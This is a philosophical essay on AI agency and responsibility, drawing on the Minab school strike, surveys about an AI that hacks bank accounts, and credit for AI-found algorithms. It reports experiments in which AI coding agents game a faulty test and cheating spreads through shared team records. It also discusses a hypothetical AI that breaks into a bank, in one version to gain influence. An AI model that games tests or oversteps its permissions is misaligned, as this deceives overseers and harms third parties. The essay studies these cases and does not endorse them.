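The advice changed Doctor A's decision in 2 cases out of 100 and Doctor B's in 18. The software has the same abilities with both doctors but nine times as much impact on Doctor B. The final decision differed from what the software alone would have chosen in 18 cases with Doctor A and 2 with Doctor B. Doctor B signs every diagnosis, but when Doctor B and the software disagree, the software's choice nearly always prevails. Soltanzadeh thinks that in this situation evaluation matters more than the formal power to decide.

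The number of changed decisions depends on two things:

changed decisions = disagreements × share of disagreements in which the doctor gives way

For Doctor B this is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the software had disagreed with her only twice, it would have changed about two decisions, even though she was just as likely to follow it. Soltanzadeh defines agency by actual impact, so the number of changed decisions is closer to what he means. But a hospital should care at least as much about the share of disagreements in which she follows the software, because if a faulty update made it disagree with her in 50 cases, she would probably follow it in about 45 of them.

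In the 80 cases of agreement, the doctor and the software would each have made the same diagnosis without the other, so by this measure neither made any difference to most of the decisions. The measure can miss effects of the agreement itself, which might have made the doctor confident enough to skip another test. Writing down an opinion first may also make doctors more independent than they usually are. A hospital could avoid this problem by withholding the advice in a random half of similar cases and comparing the decisions.

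The figures also don't measure whether the advice was good. The software has the same impact on Doctor B whether the 18 changes saved lives or caused deaths.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry. Most public information about the causes therefore comes from leaks and unnamed sources.

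American forces chose and planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, a program made by Palantir. It combines satellite images, reports and other data, suggests possible targets and helps rank them. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the system reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. With its help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

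The reports describe failures or pressures in nearly every channel. The United States had classified the site as a naval facility, and an analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, the people choosing targets never saw the analyst's note because their computer systems didn't exchange data. The change was also visible in satellite images, which showed new walls and a separate entrance. These are failures of sensation, or of passing on what somebody had sensed to the people who needed it.

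Goals mattered too. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that President Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, although the agency responsible for the old data had historically focused more on other things. The designers of the target-development platform had included alerts to re-check old intelligence, but CNN's sources said staff ignored them for the sake of "expediency". As for regulation, Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* describes a Bloomberg investigation that blamed, among other things, a rushed process and deep cuts to the teams that protect civilians.

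The main dispute is about evaluation. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. They said the compound was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the day or two before the strike. Albergotti suggests that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search could have found the school. Later reports give the software a larger role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site, and IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says the Pentagon's unreleased review listed reliance on Maven among the causes. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) likewise reports that Pentagon investigators found that outdated intelligence and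 AI-assisted targeting both contributed.

Sources also disagree about Claude, the Anthropic language model that worked with Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas the Oman Observer article says that it doesn't directly create targets.

The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. On Soltanzadeh's account, this would settle very little, because that person may have been in Doctor B's position. We would need to know how often reviewers rejected Maven's recommendations, and whether they would have approved this site without Maven's recommendation. If the school was on an old list and American forces would have bombed it anyway, Maven made little difference to which building they hit. Maven may still have had an impact by producing targets faster than people could check them. Steven Feldstein, a former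 US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that operators have so little time to review targets that meaningful human control becomes increasingly difficult.

These questions are better than asking whether a human was in the loop, because nobody seriously disputes that humans were involved, and they direct attention to things somebody can change. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, so the makers of AI tools don't supply them. This design failure began with the customer. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that after the strike, US Central Command tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. More AI may not help, since *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

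But in Soltanzadeh's terms, neither the analyst who noticed the change in 2019 nor the alerts were agents in the events of that day. They had no impact on the strike, because nobody read the analyst's note and people dismissed the alerts. This is an odd result, because investigators would want to know about both before almost anything else. The note and the alerts show that the people in charge could have found out about the school.

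### Too many agents, or too few

The note and the alerts suggest one objection to agency as impact, and Soltanzadeh's examples suggest several more. Other writers have raised the worry about hiding human decisions in print, though about AI in general. The other objections do not come from published criticism of Soltanzadeh.

Soltanzadeh accepts that dice can be agents on his account. Many people will reject the account for this reason, but he has a reasonable defence. A casino regulator has to inspect the dice because they affect who wins, even though they have no beliefs. He can add that his concept is meant for studying how decisions come about, and that we can keep another one for deciding who has rights.

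This defence works, but it limits what the new concept can do. If somebody tickles you in your sleep and your arm knocks over a glass, the person who sweeps up is as affected as if you had done it on purpose, so agency as impact can't distinguish the two cases. It also makes the fire in your grate an agent, because you move your chair closer to it. The account therefore can't replace the standard conception where people want to distinguish deeds from events. Strawson would say that Soltanzadeh has changed the subject from acting to influencing. That objection has some merit, although influence may be the more useful concept for a hospital buying software.

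The account may also leave out influence that nobody notices. Soltanzadeh says that something is an agent because people perceive it as one, and that only impacts they experience count. But a doctor with automation bias typically believes she has made up her own mind. If the software is an agent only when she perceives its influence, the account doesn't cover automation bias, which is one of the phenomena that motivated it.

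Soltanzadeh's best reply is to separate being influenced from knowing about it. Carbon monoxide affects people who don't know it is there. The software plays a role in the doctor's work even if she doesn't realise it, and a researcher can discover this later by comparing her first and final opinions. This fits his claim that people can't decide on a whim what counts as an agent. However, he would then have to give up the claim that perception makes something an agent. He would also have to say whose activities count, since the software affects the doctor, the patient and the researcher in different ways.

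The expert technician whom everyone ignores raises the opposite worry. It seems insulting to call her less of an agent because her managers don't listen, and perverse that they can take away her agency by not listening. Soltanzadeh can reply that she really has no influence at that company, and that anyone who wants safer products needs to know this. She keeps all her rights, because he leaves those to capacity-based accounts.

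That is a good answer about the technician, but the Minab case also involves people who failed to act on what others had found. Someone who reads a warning and orders the strike anyway obviously has an impact. It is less clear whether an official has one if he could have connected the two computer systems and never did. Soltanzadeh could count such omissions by asking what would have happened if the official had acted, but he would then need a way to limit them, because countless people could have prevented the strike by doing something unusual. The natural limit is to count only those whose job it was to act, but that relies on duties, which are not a kind of impact.

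### Degrees, capacities and who has to answer

We can measure impact within one channel, as with the hundred diagnoses, but there is no obvious unit for comparing channels. Suppose the company that makes the software sets it to mark even tiny shadows as suspicious, and Doctor B follows nearly all of its advice. We could ask how many diagnoses would change if the company chose another setting, and how many would change if the hospital employed another doctor. Both numbers would depend on which alternative we had in mind. For example, replacing Doctor B with Doctor A would change many diagnoses, but replacing her with an equally compliant colleague would change none.

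Soltanzadeh could reply that regulators need to know which change would prevent the most harm, and rarely need one total for each agent. They can test particular changes one at a time. This is convincing, but it means giving up a single scale that ranks agents by impact. Dung's dimensions led to much the same result.

The channels also reintroduce capacities. Soltanzadeh explains goal setting as forming intentions for the hybrid, and intention is central to the standard conception. To determine whether the AI system in the bank-account case set any goals, we would apparently have to settle whether it can intend anything, the argument he hoped to avoid. Evaluation similarly seems to require the capacity to process information.

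Soltanzadeh can accept some of this. He writes at one point that capacities are irrelevant to whether something is an agent, but later says that the ones that lead to an impact are relevant. He could also define goal setting without intentions, as whatever determines the result that the rest of the hybrid works towards. The line of text in which the user asked for money would then count as goal setting, and so would a sub-goal that the system wrote for itself. An investigator could check whether the text determined the result by rerunning the system with different text, as in List's test. But the channel would no longer explain why goal setting matters in criminal law, since what matters there is what people meant to do.

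The most serious difficulty is that impact alone doesn't determine who should answer for a harm. Soltanzadeh leaves the connection between agency and responsibility to further research. Calling the software an agent might also help the people behind it avoid blame. *Why AI Doesn't Need A 'Mind' To Matter* (Bariach, 2026) argues that the behaviour of AI systems matters whether or not they have minds, but accepts the critics' point that attributing agency to them can obscure the human decisions behind their design and use. In the case of Minab, an article in the legal publication Lawfare similarly argues that the problem lies with the Defense Department and not with whether AI was involved.

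Soltanzadeh partly answers this by saying that people can exercise a great deal of agency through design and regulation, even when a machine dominates the moment of use. An inquiry that works through all six channels at Minab will consider the officials who cut the civilian-protection teams and the customers who didn't ask for better safeguards, as well as the program. It will then have a list of people to question, who will find it harder to avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

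The list doesn't show what any of them did wrong. Suppose two officers each approve a strike on a school, with exactly the same effect. One dismissed a warning that the intelligence was out of date, and the other received no warning and had no reason to expect one. They have the same impact and therefore the same degree of agency, but most of us would blame only the first.

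## Which thing acted: people, models, systems and companies

When we accuse an AI system of something, it is often unclear what we are accusing. In "It broke into the accounts", "it" could mean a file stored on thousands of computers, a program that ran for an hour and then stopped, or the company that sells access to both. By contrast, when two officers approve the same strike, we know who they are, even though they may deserve different amounts of blame.

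Suppose a tenor in a choir sings a wrong note because of a misprint in the score. The misprint caused the mistake, but singing the note was the tenor's action. If a critic writes that "they sang a wrong note", "they" could mean the one tenor, all the tenors or the whole choir. These are separate questions about cause, action and unit. When somebody acts alone, they have nearly the same answer, so mixing them up does no harm.

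In the bank-account case, the causes include the user's request, the AI system's choice of method and the bank's weak security. Whether anything besides the request was an action depends on which theory of agency we accept. Two people who agree that the AI system acted may still have different things in mind, and there are at least six candidates. One person may mean the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay the same from one task to the next. The other may mean an instance, a single run of the model with its own instructions and history.

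| Candidate | Reason to pick it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Every copy shares them, so the same thing could happen elsewhere | They are a stored file, and other runs of it were probably drafting emails that day |
| One running instance | It held the request, the history and the plan | It can't reach a bank without tools |
| The model with its tools | Together they could move the money | The parts may come from different companies |
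| A group of agents | Several instances may have divided up the job | They may have had no common plan |
| The user with the system | One supplied the goal and the other the method | The user never accepted the method |
| The company | It trained and released the system and can change it | Nobody there chose the bank or knew about the break-in |

A human burglar wants money, makes a plan and can physically carry it out. In this case, the goal came from the user, the plan from the model and the access from the tools, so a candidate for the agent that includes one of these may leave out another.

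We can't identify which thing acted just by asking what we would fix. A choir that sang a wrong note because of a misprint would correct the score, although the choir did the singing. Similarly, the bank would want to stop the instance, and a regulator might want the company to withdraw the weights, but those remedies don't show whether the instance or the weights acted.

### How people divide up the bank robbery

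Carro and Lagnado wrote the bank-account case to study how ordinary people identify the causes of such a loss. They ran five studies with British and American adults recruited through the online panel Prolific. Each participant read one version of the story and rated every party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much it deserved blame and how well it could have foreseen what would happen. Participants also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party. They rated each party on a separate scale, so the ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

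In Study 1, which used the basic story, 50 participants rated the AI system at 80.4 for causality and the user at 42.2. They also rated the AI system higher for blame (78.4 versus 45) and foreseeability (67.9 versus 38.1). Of their explanations for these ratings, 26% mentioned intent or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken norm.

Study 2 varied who set the goal and the means, with about 160 people split across three versions. When the user set only the goal, the AI system scored 79.5 for causality and the user 50.9, much as before. When the user told the AI system to get the money by infiltrating the bank, the user scored higher, at 82 against 62.2 for the AI system. The gap in blame was wider, at 86.7 for the user and 47.4 for the AI system.

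In the remaining version, the AI system also set the goal. The user only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the system inferred that money would increase its own influence. The ratings barely changed, at 78.1 for the AI system and 48 for the user. Participants evidently cared much more about who chose the crime than who chose the goal. It would be a mistake to read 48 on this scale as "about half responsible", because this user hadn't asked for anything.

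Study 3, with 160 participants, swapped the roles. An AI system told a man either to make money by infiltrating the bank or simply to make money quickly, and the man did the hacking. The table gives the rounded causality ratings beside those from Study 2.

| | User instructs, AI hacks | AI instructs, man hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor specifies the hacking | User 82, AI 62 | Man 84, AI 56 |
| Instructor asks only for money | User 51, AI 80 | Man 93, AI 27 |

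Participants rated the AI system as the bigger cause only when it both chose the crime and carried it out. They also rated humans higher than AI systems for doing the same thing. A hacker who chose the method scored 93 if human and 80 if artificial, and an instructor who asked only for money scored 51 if human and 27 if artificial. Carro and Lagnado suspect that people see an AI system as less free than a person to depart from its instructions.

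Study 4, which analysed the answers of 159 people, added the company that developed the system. In one version, the developer had discovered in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. The user, who had ordered the hacking, scored 85.7 for causality, the developer 77.9 and the AI system 54.3. In the other version, the developer hadn't tested the system properly, and the user asked for money and then went grocery shopping. The developer scored 81.8, the AI system 73.3 and the user 38.1. The developer scored high in both versions, although it was the furthest from the theft.

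Study 5, with 160 participants, split the AI system into a language model, which interpreted the request and worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the tool that did the hacking a causality score of 78.4, compared with 68.7 for the language model that planned it and 25 for the user. In many real AI agents, the executing part is ordinary software, and few engineers would put most of the blame on it. But participants had only the story to go by, and it described the tool as "agentic" and working "autonomously".

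Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer, or dividing up the system, takes some of the responsibility off the user, whose responsibility score was 50.9 in Study 2. But some of the drop may be because the Study 2 story mentions the user's political campaign and the stories in Studies 4 and 5 don't. In Study 1, which also left out the campaign, the user scored 42.2. Compared with Study 1, adding the developer lowered the user's score by about 4 points instead of 13, while dividing up the system still lowered it by about 17.

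Studies of this kind can show which details change people's minds. This matters because courts often rely on common sense when they decide what caused a harm, and a jury might reason much as these participants did. But the answers can't show which attribution is right. The story already described the AI system as deciding, so someone who doubts that software decides anything had no way to object. Carro and Lagnado also chose the candidates, so nobody could answer that the user and the system had acted together, or pick the weights instead of the instance.

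The studies also asked about cause and blame, not about whose action it was. The misprint in the score could be rated 80 for causing the wrong note, even though the singer sang it. It is unclear whether the pattern extends beyond bank robbery. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier research in which people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved, and a study set on a farm in which people blamed a robot less than a person or company that made the same decision.

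### Supervisors, partners and working dogs

Philosophers have their own reasons for tracing a machine's actions to a person. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) accepts that automated cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but argues that they exercise it in collaboration with the people in charge of them.

Nyholm distinguishes several kinds of agency, starting with the simplest. A robot that roams a room and drops objects of a certain shape into a bucket has basic agency, because it pursues a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings. An agent that also follows rules, as a footballer does, has principled agency. If an authority watches over it and can stop it or take control, its agency is supervised and deferential. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and either answer it or change course. An automated car follows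 traffic laws while a driver or the company's engineers supervise it, so Nyholm classes its agency as supervised but not responsible.

Whether a supervised activity is a collaboration depends on whose goal it serves. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If her father asks her to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, they are doing the gardening together, even if she does most of the work, because the goal is his. An automated car takes its passenger to a shop because the passenger wants to go there, so Nyholm counts the trip as a collaboration too.

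Nyholm also describes an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative, with the child carrying the gun and doing most of the work. We would hold the adult responsible. This fits the version of the bank-account case in which the user orders the hacking, and Carro and Lagnado's participants agreed with Nyholm about that version. In the basic version, the user is more like a father who tells his daughter to earn some money and then leaves for the shops. If she robs a bank, she does it to serve his goal, but it would be odd to say that they robbed the bank together.

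Another question is which humans are the partners. In February 2016 one of Google's cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some responsibility. In May a man died when his Tesla, on autopilot, collided with a truck, and Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm doesn't think one answer fits every case. He suggests asking who is supervising the machine, who can start, stop or take it over, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch what it does, and who understands roughly how it works. In the bank-account case, nobody was watching the system, the user could presumably have stopped it, and the company understood it better than the user did.

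De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that several people can be involved without obviously collaborating. The user who asked for money and the engineers who trained the model had probably never met. Nyholm grants that apportioning responsibility in such cases is very difficult, and that his account wouldn't cover machines that people could no longer control or switch off.

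Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, denies that supervised machines and their supervisors act together. Michael Bratman's account distinguishes two people taking a walk together from two who happen to walk down the same street. To walk together, each must intend that they do so, partly because the other intends it too. Their more detailed plans must also fit together, and both must know all this. A passenger in an automated car need only intend to use the car to get home, and the car need only drive there. Köhler compares such machines to horses or police dogs, which people use as instruments although they have some agency of their own.

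Bratman's conditions also help to sort the newer cases. A coding agent that drafts a plan, lets the developer edit it and then adjusts its own steps comes much closer to meeting them than a car does, at least if we allow that it has intentions. The break-in falls far short. Even if the user and the system both intended to make money together, their plans didn't fit, because the user didn't know that the system's plan involved breaking into a bank. "The user with the system" is therefore a reasonable answer when the user accepts the means, but not when the means would have appalled the user.

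### Whether a prompt makes a partner

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier used Nyholm's idea of collaboration against Floridi's claim that language models are agents without intelligence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model produces no text without a prompt, and no useful text unless somebody chooses the prompt well and checks the result.
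2. The user and the model therefore produce the text together.
3. Only an agent can act, so what produced the text is a collaborative agent with the user and the model as its parts.
4. The user understands what the text means and supervises its production.
5. The agent that produced the text is therefore not free of intelligence.

This is a good description of one way people use chatbots. Somebody who writes a letter by trying six prompts, rejecting four answers and correcting the fifth has contributed a lot to it. It also explains why it can be misleading to test a model alone and then report what "the AI" wrote.

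The first claim gives only weak support to the second. An editor may commission an article, send it back twice and correct the ending. The article wouldn't exist without her, but somebody else wrote it. A result can depend on two contributors without their forming a single agent that performs a single act. The first claim has also become less true since 2023. A user can now type one sentence and leave a system to work for days, and the less the user does after that, the less they are supervising it. Van Lier did say she was describing the models of the time.

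### Twenty thousand agents or one model

The cases so far involve one user and one AI system. Companies also run many instances side by side that read and build on one another's work. In those cases, even "the AI system" may be too large or too small a unit to treat as the agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that bear on this, although they were meant to study cheating.

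Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to get round the tests, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task properly. Cheating included writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

Vaid tested agents that were all instances of one model, with the same weights and the same rule against cheating. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Saying that the weights cheated doesn't explain why agents working alone so seldom did.

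The model's weights still affect whether cheating happens. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So a description of the culprit has to include the model, though the model is only part of it.

The team may be partly responsible, but some of what looked like peer pressure came from whoever wrote the team's instructions. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nobody to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received that sentence. Agents in teams cheated in only 4 of 68 cases when the record was empty and the sentence was missing.

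Another pair of experiments comes closest to showing where the habit of cheating lies. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh instance took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the difference disappeared with the conversation, even though the weights were the same and the work continued. This is a good reason to treat the instance as a separate unit.

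What we treat as the agent also affects how many agents we count. Vaid reports 20,111 agents because the study counts every model session that submitted work, once for each round. Of these, 16,129 ran the same model. If the study counted by weights instead, those would be one agent that took part 16,129 times.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But a behaviour can spread through a group, as yawning does, without being an act of the group. On List's test, a group can be an agent only if it has goals of its own, and nothing suggests that these networks decided as groups to cheat. Every cheating agent whose code Vaid examined in the first experiment had written its own version. It therefore seems right to say that the individual instances cheated, while the record and the instructions explain why so many did.

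Vaid concludes that developers should test models alongside other agents, because tests of lone agents miss this behaviour. We can accept this and still blame the instance, just as a driver is still the one driving even if we learn most about him by watching him with friends in the car.

### Who solved 3SUM

People have reasons to avoid blame and claim credit, so an answer about the bank robbery should be tested on an admirable act too. Finding a much faster method for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, would be such an act. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. A related problem, finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, takes about n³ steps for n points. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, and many other results in computer science assumed that no method could lower the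 exponents.

In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponents for the two problems to 1.9992 and 2.9995. They write that Claude discovered the algorithm, and that they then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it. By their account, an Anthropic employee who was looking into open problems in cryptography had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some constructions. The model instead developed the algorithm, in a session that produced 16 million tokens of output with no human input.

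Anthropic then showed the algorithm to the two computer scientists. They replaced part of the argument with results that other people had already proved, and worked out a version that answers questions about single table entries as the questions arrive. They take full responsibility for the paper. Others soon shortened the argument further in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026).

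Van Lier's argument implies that the model and the employee made the discovery together. But the employee had asked for something else and took no part in the session. The user in the bank-account case also made a request and got a result he hadn't imagined. If we say that the user didn't rob the bank, we should also say that the employee didn't discover the algorithm. Anyone who accepts the credit but refuses the blame needs to point to a difference between the cases other than how pleasant the outcome was.

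Alman and Vassilevska Williams made a different contribution. They had already tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. After Claude discovered a working algorithm, they turned it into a mathematical result that people could follow and use. "Claude discovered it and they strengthened it" is therefore more accurate than any sentence with a single subject.

Even the name "Claude" refers to several things here. An internal research model found the algorithm. The authors used the publicly available Claude for help with writing, figures and checking details. After they had finished, Anthropic used an internal research model to verify the main results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A reader who buys access to Claude because of the 3SUM result may get a different model from the one that found the algorithm.

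Other announcements put the person first. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude". That phrase may be accurate if he directed the work and supplied some of the ideas, but it would fit equally well if he had typed one line and waited, so readers can't tell from the wording alone who did what.

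Sometimes the smallest unit that deserves credit is a group. According to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, two agents working together found the key idea for an attack on a proposed digital-signature scheme. The person who ran the experiment only managed the project and had no particularly relevant expertise. If each agent supplied part of the idea, crediting only one of them would be arbitrary. In Vaid's networks, by contrast, each agent could have cheated without the others, and some did.

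Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a stricter rule for human credit. When we assess a paper as a human contribution, we should subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains is the indispensable human input, such as choosing the problem, making the decisive observation or taking responsibility for the mathematics. A university deciding on a promotion might want such a rule. But the rule measures what somebody added to what machines can already do, so it gives a mathematician no credit for a proof that took her a month if a standard AI tool could find it in an hour, even though she did prove it.

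In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether people, AI or both together make the discoveries. That is surely right for people who use the theorem, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether to expect another discovery from the same source, since they need to know what the source was.

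### A rule for naming the unit

These cases suggest a rule that a journalist, an investigator or the editor of a journal could follow:

1. Describe what happened with the most specific verb the evidence supports, such as "broke into the accounts" and not "caused the losses".
2. Name the smallest unit that both settled on doing this and carried it out.
3. Give everyone else a verb of their own, such as "asked", "released", "approved" or "checked".

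In the basic bank-account case, the smallest unit that both settled on the break-in and carried it out is an instance of the model running with its tools. The weights alone carried nothing out, and the user didn't settle on a break-in. A good report would say that the instance broke into the accounts, that the user had asked it for money, and that the company had released the system without proper tests, if that is what happened. If the user orders the hacking, he settles on it and the system carries it out, so the smallest unit is the two together. In ordinary English, we would say that he robbed the bank with an AI system. A company can also be the smallest unit, for instance when a release goes through five committees and no single employee decides on it.

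Settling on an action is different from influencing the choice. One sentence in Vaid's instructions had a large effect on how many agents cheated, and an account of the case should say what the person who wrote it did. But if every influence counted as part of the unit that acted, the unit would keep growing, as the hybrid does when it grows to include the radar operator and then the army. To find what settled on the action, an investigator can look for the point at which the alternatives narrowed to one. In the bank-account case, this is the stretch of text in which the system compared its options, provided that the text actually guided what the system did next.

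The line between settling and influencing isn't sharp. Suppose the user had typed "generate money quickly, and I don't care how". He still didn't choose the bank, but he gave up his objection to it in advance. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that makes him part of the unit.

Instances also have less clear boundaries than people. During a long task, the scaffold may summarise the history and start the model afresh, or one instance may hand parts of the job to others. If one run plans the break-in and another executes it, then under the rule the two count together as what acted, but we can find this out only if somebody kept the logs. Vaid's experiment with the notes suggests that a handover can change how a system behaves, so it would be careless to assume that the same thing began and finished the job.

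The rule also doesn't establish that the unit acted. Someone who accepts the self-maintenance test will say that the instance only carried out an operation, and can still use the rule to say where that happened. Even an accurate answer may be of little use to the bank, because by the time it notices the missing money, the instance that took it has probably stopped running and left only a log.

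## Responsibility once acting and answering come apart

When the police catch a human burglar, they have found both the person who broke in and the person who has to answer for it. In the bank-account case, they might find a complete log of what the AI system did and still have nobody to charge. People usually go from acting to answering without noticing the step, but it depends on an argument:

1. Whoever acts can answer for what they do.
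2. Some AI systems act.
3. Some AI systems can therefore answer for what they do.

Being answerable for an action means that other people can fairly ask you to explain yourself, blame you, or make you put things right. If whatever acts is answerable for what it does, and AI systems act, then AI systems are answerable for what they do. Few people accept this conclusion for present systems, so most have to reject a premise. Barandiaran and Almendros reject the second, because they think language models carry out operations and not actions. List and Nyholm reject the first, since both think that something can act without being fit for blame. Floridi and Sanders keep both premises by weakening what it means to be answerable. Someone who is sure of the first premise can also argue that, since AI systems can't answer for anything, they don't act.

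But the first premise is too strong. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, points out that dogs perform acts although only people can deliberate on reasons. A toddler who throws a cup has acted too. Both cases still fit a weaker premise, that when something acts, somebody can answer for it, such as the dog's owner or the child's parents. The worry is that even this premise may fail for AI systems.

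### Candles, lifts and the responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the premise that we can fairly hold a person responsible only if she knew the particular facts surrounding her action and had control, meaning that she could freely choose between suitable alternatives in light of those facts. With ordinary machines, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If you burn your house down with one, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

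Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It also couldn't have removed all such errors, because the lift learns by making them. Supervision doesn't always help either. Nobody can check the decisions of sixteen lifts as they happen, and a machine that diagnoses lung cancer is used in remote areas because no senior pathologist is there, so none can check its diagnoses.

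Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. He doesn't expect society to give up such machines, so he thinks morality and the law will have to change.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. This weakens his argument more than he admits. A farmer who keeps a bad-tempered bull in a field with a public footpath can't predict which walker it will charge, but we still blame him when it charges one. Matthias correctly replies that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts working almost perfectly, is no guarantee against a particular error, but people often have to answer for taking a risk when they knew only the odds.

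Most AI agents don't adjust their weights while they work, so they aren't quite the learning machines that Matthias had in mind. They raise the same problem, because no programmer wrote the steps of the break-in and no manual could list everything a general-purpose system might do when somebody asks it for money. The two conditions apply to the bank-account case as follows:

| | Knowledge | Control |
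|---|---|---|
| User | He didn't know that the system would rob a bank, though he may have known that such systems take improper shortcuts | He could have insisted on legal methods, or watched and stopped the run, but he didn't choose the method |
| Developer | It couldn't have known which bank or when, though it may have known that the system was capable of this | It decided on the training, the safeguards and the release, but took no part in the run |

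There is a responsibility gap only if neither the user nor the developer is to blame. In the standard philosophical example, the developer has built and tested the system carefully, nobody intended the harm, and nobody could have foreseen even that kind of failure. There is therefore no gap in Carro and Lagnado's version where the developer had already seen the system suggest attacks on banks. Vaid and others have shown models breaking explicit rules to finish a task, so developers will also find it harder to say that nobody could have foreseen such behavior. Real gaps are probably rarer than Matthias feared, but a developer could still run every known test and miss something.

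### Whom to try for a war crime

Better testing might close the gap if every failure were a malfunction, but *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes one that isn't. An aircraft controlled by AI bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no mistake about who they are, and it has a reason, such as that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. We would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime.

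Sparrow considers three parties who might be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, so the buyers accepted that risk. In any case, if the weapon is really autonomous, it can make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

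The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose where to land. Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages or locking it up would be punishment only if we would feel we had seriously wronged the robot on learning that it was innocent. A robot that could suffer in this way would have moral claims on us, so losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier. This would defeat the army's purpose in using robots, which was to avoid such losses.

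Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that using them would be wrong because, in a just war, somebody must be able to answer for each death, and the families of dead soldiers are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. Requiring a human to approve each attack would help for a time, but Sparrow expects the speed of battle to make this impractical. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on software that has already marked an aircraft as hostile.

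Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers partly undermines his own argument. Most of us blame a commander who sends children into battle, and we blame him more when they kill civilians, even though he didn't control each shot. Sparrow can reply that we blame the commander for sending them and not for the particular killing. But then someone still has to answer to the families, even if he can't tell them why this person died.

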